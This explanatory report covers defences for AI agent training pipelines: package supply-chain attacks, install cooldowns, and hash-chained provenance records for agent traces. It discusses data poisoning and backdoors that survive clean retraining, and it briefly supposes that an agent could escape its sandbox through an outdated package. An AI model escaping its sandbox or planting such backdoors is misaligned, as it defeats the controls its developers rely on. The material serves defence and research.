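In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid attestations. They compromised 84 package files from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attackers had got their code into TanStack's real release process, so the attestations correctly named its repository and build process.

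SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains what went wrong. SLSA is a set of build security standards divided into levels. Build Level 1 requires a build record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing credentials where no build step can reach them.

The SLSA project says that npm's system meets only Level 2, although several reports described the TanStack packages as having Level 3 attestations. It also says that Level 3 isolation would have stopped this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument is sound, because the attackers relied on one build influencing another and on reaching the signing credentials. LiteLLM's build system had a similar weakness because it ran every step in one shared space.

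On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build process that someone else maintains, so they have to trust whoever controls that process. Isolating the build also doesn't remove malicious code that was already in the source.

The malicious TanStack packages would have passed a check that they came from the expected build process. An alert for packages published by failed build runs might have caught them within minutes, because the runs that published them had failed. An independent party might also have caught them by rebuilding the packages from source on separate machines and comparing the results. This check would have been even simpler for LiteLLM, because the malicious versions had no matching source release to rebuild.

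Build records are also useful after an attack. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones writes that they helped responders trace what happened when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision.

### Waiting a few days

A developer can avoid many malicious releases by waiting a few days after a release before installing it. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. Telnyx, the next package the group attacked, was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

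Other attacks on popular packages have also been short. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones, which is a weaker claim than stopping most of the 21. Widely reported incidents may also be the ones that people caught quickly.

PyPI's response times suggest how long a wait should be. In 2025, PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours, though a few took as long as four days. These times start when someone reports the malware, and a quiet attack may go unnoticed for weeks.

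Many update tools now offer waiting periods, but it is less common for projects to use them. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April, ten months after the feature became available, 135 of them (9%) had tried a waiting period. Among those that kept a general delay, seven days was the most common choice. Most projects probably never changed the settings, so a default delay matters more than an optional one. In July, GitHub announced a default three-day wait for everyone in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

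In September, Willison called waiting periods "our best defense right now". Their main weakness is that they rely on someone else spotting the attack first. An engineer found the LiteLLM malware because a laptop installed it within minutes of its release and froze. If everyone waited three days, discovery during that time would depend on security companies that scan new releases. PyPI already works with such companies, so waiting would still offer some protection, but it would delay accidental discoveries like this one until after the waiting period.

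GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor designed to stay dormant. A three-day wait would also do little to protect a shared training environment if someone had altered its scorer, since people might not notice the change in that time.

### The cost of slower fixes

The same delay that keeps out malicious releases also keeps out security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt fixed versions of packages they depended on:

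| Use of Dependabot | Median days from release to adoption |
|---|---|
| No sign of use | 110.6 |
| Evidence of security updates | 73.2 |
| Set to propose every new version | 10.4 |

Dependabot may not explain the whole difference, because the projects in the last row may simply have more attentive maintainers. Still, a delay of three to ten days is short compared with the months that many projects already take to update, and never updating a pin is much worse than waiting a few days.

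*Original Sin of npm* (2026) advises JavaScript developers to accept new minor releases automatically instead of pinning one version, because slow adoption of fixes prolongs exposure. This contradicts PyPI's advice to use lock files. For applications, PyPI's advice is better after 2026, provided that a tool proposes updates and a person merges them. Developers then get the fixes without automatically installing releases that are only an hour old.

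Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, but it can recognise one only after someone publishes an advisory. Maintainers often release the fix first, and until the advisory appears, Dependabot delays the fix like any other new version.

Old packages are partly an advantage in a benchmark, since every model should be tested on the same software. Outsiders also can't easily attack a container with no network connection. But the agent inside can, and a known flaw in an old package might let it escape the sandbox, so a developer who freezes an environment for a year should still patch the machine that runs it.

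### Web pages, tool outputs and scorers

Hashes work well for packages because a package isn't supposed to change after publication, but web pages change all the time. The hash check that dataset maintainers adopted after Carlini's study would discard 62% of the CC-3M images still online, including pictures that a website had only resized.

A looser fingerprint that tolerated resizing would keep more images, but it would also let an attacker make small changes. Losing images to a stricter fingerprint may be acceptable to developers with plenty of data but not to those who need a rare kind of picture.

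Pages from a general web crawl have no original version to check them against. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This makes attacks harder, but it would exclude most of what an agent needs, such as a particular bug report or a shop's returns policy, which may appear on only one site.

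An encrypted connection to a website doesn't solve this either. It shows that the page came from whoever controls the domain now, and someone who buys an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it.

Tool outputs are even harder to verify, because a tool often computes a new answer for each request and no one can know the right hash in advance. A developer who runs the tool locally can pin its code. If an outside company runs it, the company could sign each answer, but the signature would only show that the answer came from that company. In Boisvert's experiment, the attacker controlled the compliance tool, so its poisoned answers would have had valid signatures.

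A scorer written as a script is easy to pin, along with its packages. Pinning shows that every run used the same scoring rule, but it doesn't show that the rule was right. A language model used as a judge is less stable if its provider can change the model without changing its name. The developer can reduce this problem by using a downloaded model with a known hash, or by periodically rescoring a fixed set of old runs to check whether the scores have changed.

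### A source record for every trace

A developer can't know in advance which pages and tools are safe, so the next best option is to record which ones each trace used. A useful record would include the hash of the task and container image, the model that produced the trace, the scorer's version, and the address, time and saved content of every page and tool output.

The record itself needs protection, because an intruder who poisoned a trace would also want to hide where it came from. One way is to include the hash of each entry in the next:

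$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the record of trace $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old record changes every later hash. An intruder with full access could recompute them all, so the developer should regularly sign the latest hash and keep a copy elsewhere.

If each trace records the pages it used, a developer who later learns that a page was poisoned can find every trace that used it, delete those traces and retrain. Source records would also help when a filter misses poisoned samples, as the best filter in Boisvert's WebArena test did with roughly 380. A developer could look up which pages the flagged samples had in common, then remove all other samples from those pages, including those the filter missed.

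The method works only once there is some initial sign of tampering, which a record can't provide. On τ-Bench, the same filter flagged poisoned samples only slightly more often than clean ones, so grouping its alarms by tool would barely distinguish the compromised tool from the others.

Deleting the poisoned traces doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. Since a backdoor can survive further training on clean data, the developer should retrain from a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned trace. Any other model that learned from the affected model's traces may need the same treatment, so the record should name the model that produced each trace. It should also list any notes the agent read from other runs, such as those on the message board that OpenAI's agents shared.

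No developer appears to have publicly described a system that does all of this for agent traces. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance last updated in March 2026, describes methods for tracking every change to a dataset as still in development. Parts of such a system exist. BenchShield logs what crosses each boundary in a test run, and Prime Intellect's tool records a hash for each shared environment. Neither is designed to find and remove poisoned training data.

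### Official guidance

The NSA's May 2025 guidance comes closest to describing such a system. It recommends a signed, append-only database that records where data came from and how it has changed. It also recommends that developers sign the original data used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other post-training, and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. It advises developers to abort a training run and audit the data if the database fails its certificate check at the start of the run.

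The NSA wrote these non-binding recommendations mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. Traces would count as training data under them, but they don't cover agents' environments, live tool outputs or scorers. A developer could follow them fully and still sign a dataset of traces that a malicious web page had already corrupted.

Some of the advice is also outdated. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents worked as well in much larger datasets as in smaller ones. The NSA also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of poisoning, but in several experiments the backdoored agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

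The Australian guidance, which agencies from seven other countries co-signed, states more clearly that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and don't reveal changes made before publication. It also recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until tests have found no obvious problems. It tells readers to look for more specific advice on agents.

Six agencies from five countries published more specific advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, it recommends trusted registries for outside components, lists of approved tools, readable logs of what agents do with those tools, and a software bill of materials (an inventory of every component). The inventory would have helped a company find LiteLLM among its indirect dependencies in March. The logs could supply part of a trace record, but the guidance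 is mainly for organisations deploying agents, and a log meant for reviewing one agent's actions may not preserve the exact page it read.

The US government has also begun work on standards. In January, it asked for information on agent security, including data poisoning, prompt injection and models with deliberate backdoors (Federal Register, 2026). In February, NIST started a programme on standards for agents, which SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes as covering security, identity and how agents work together. A standard way to identify tool servers would help developers who find a compromised server use their trace records to work out which traces contain its answers.
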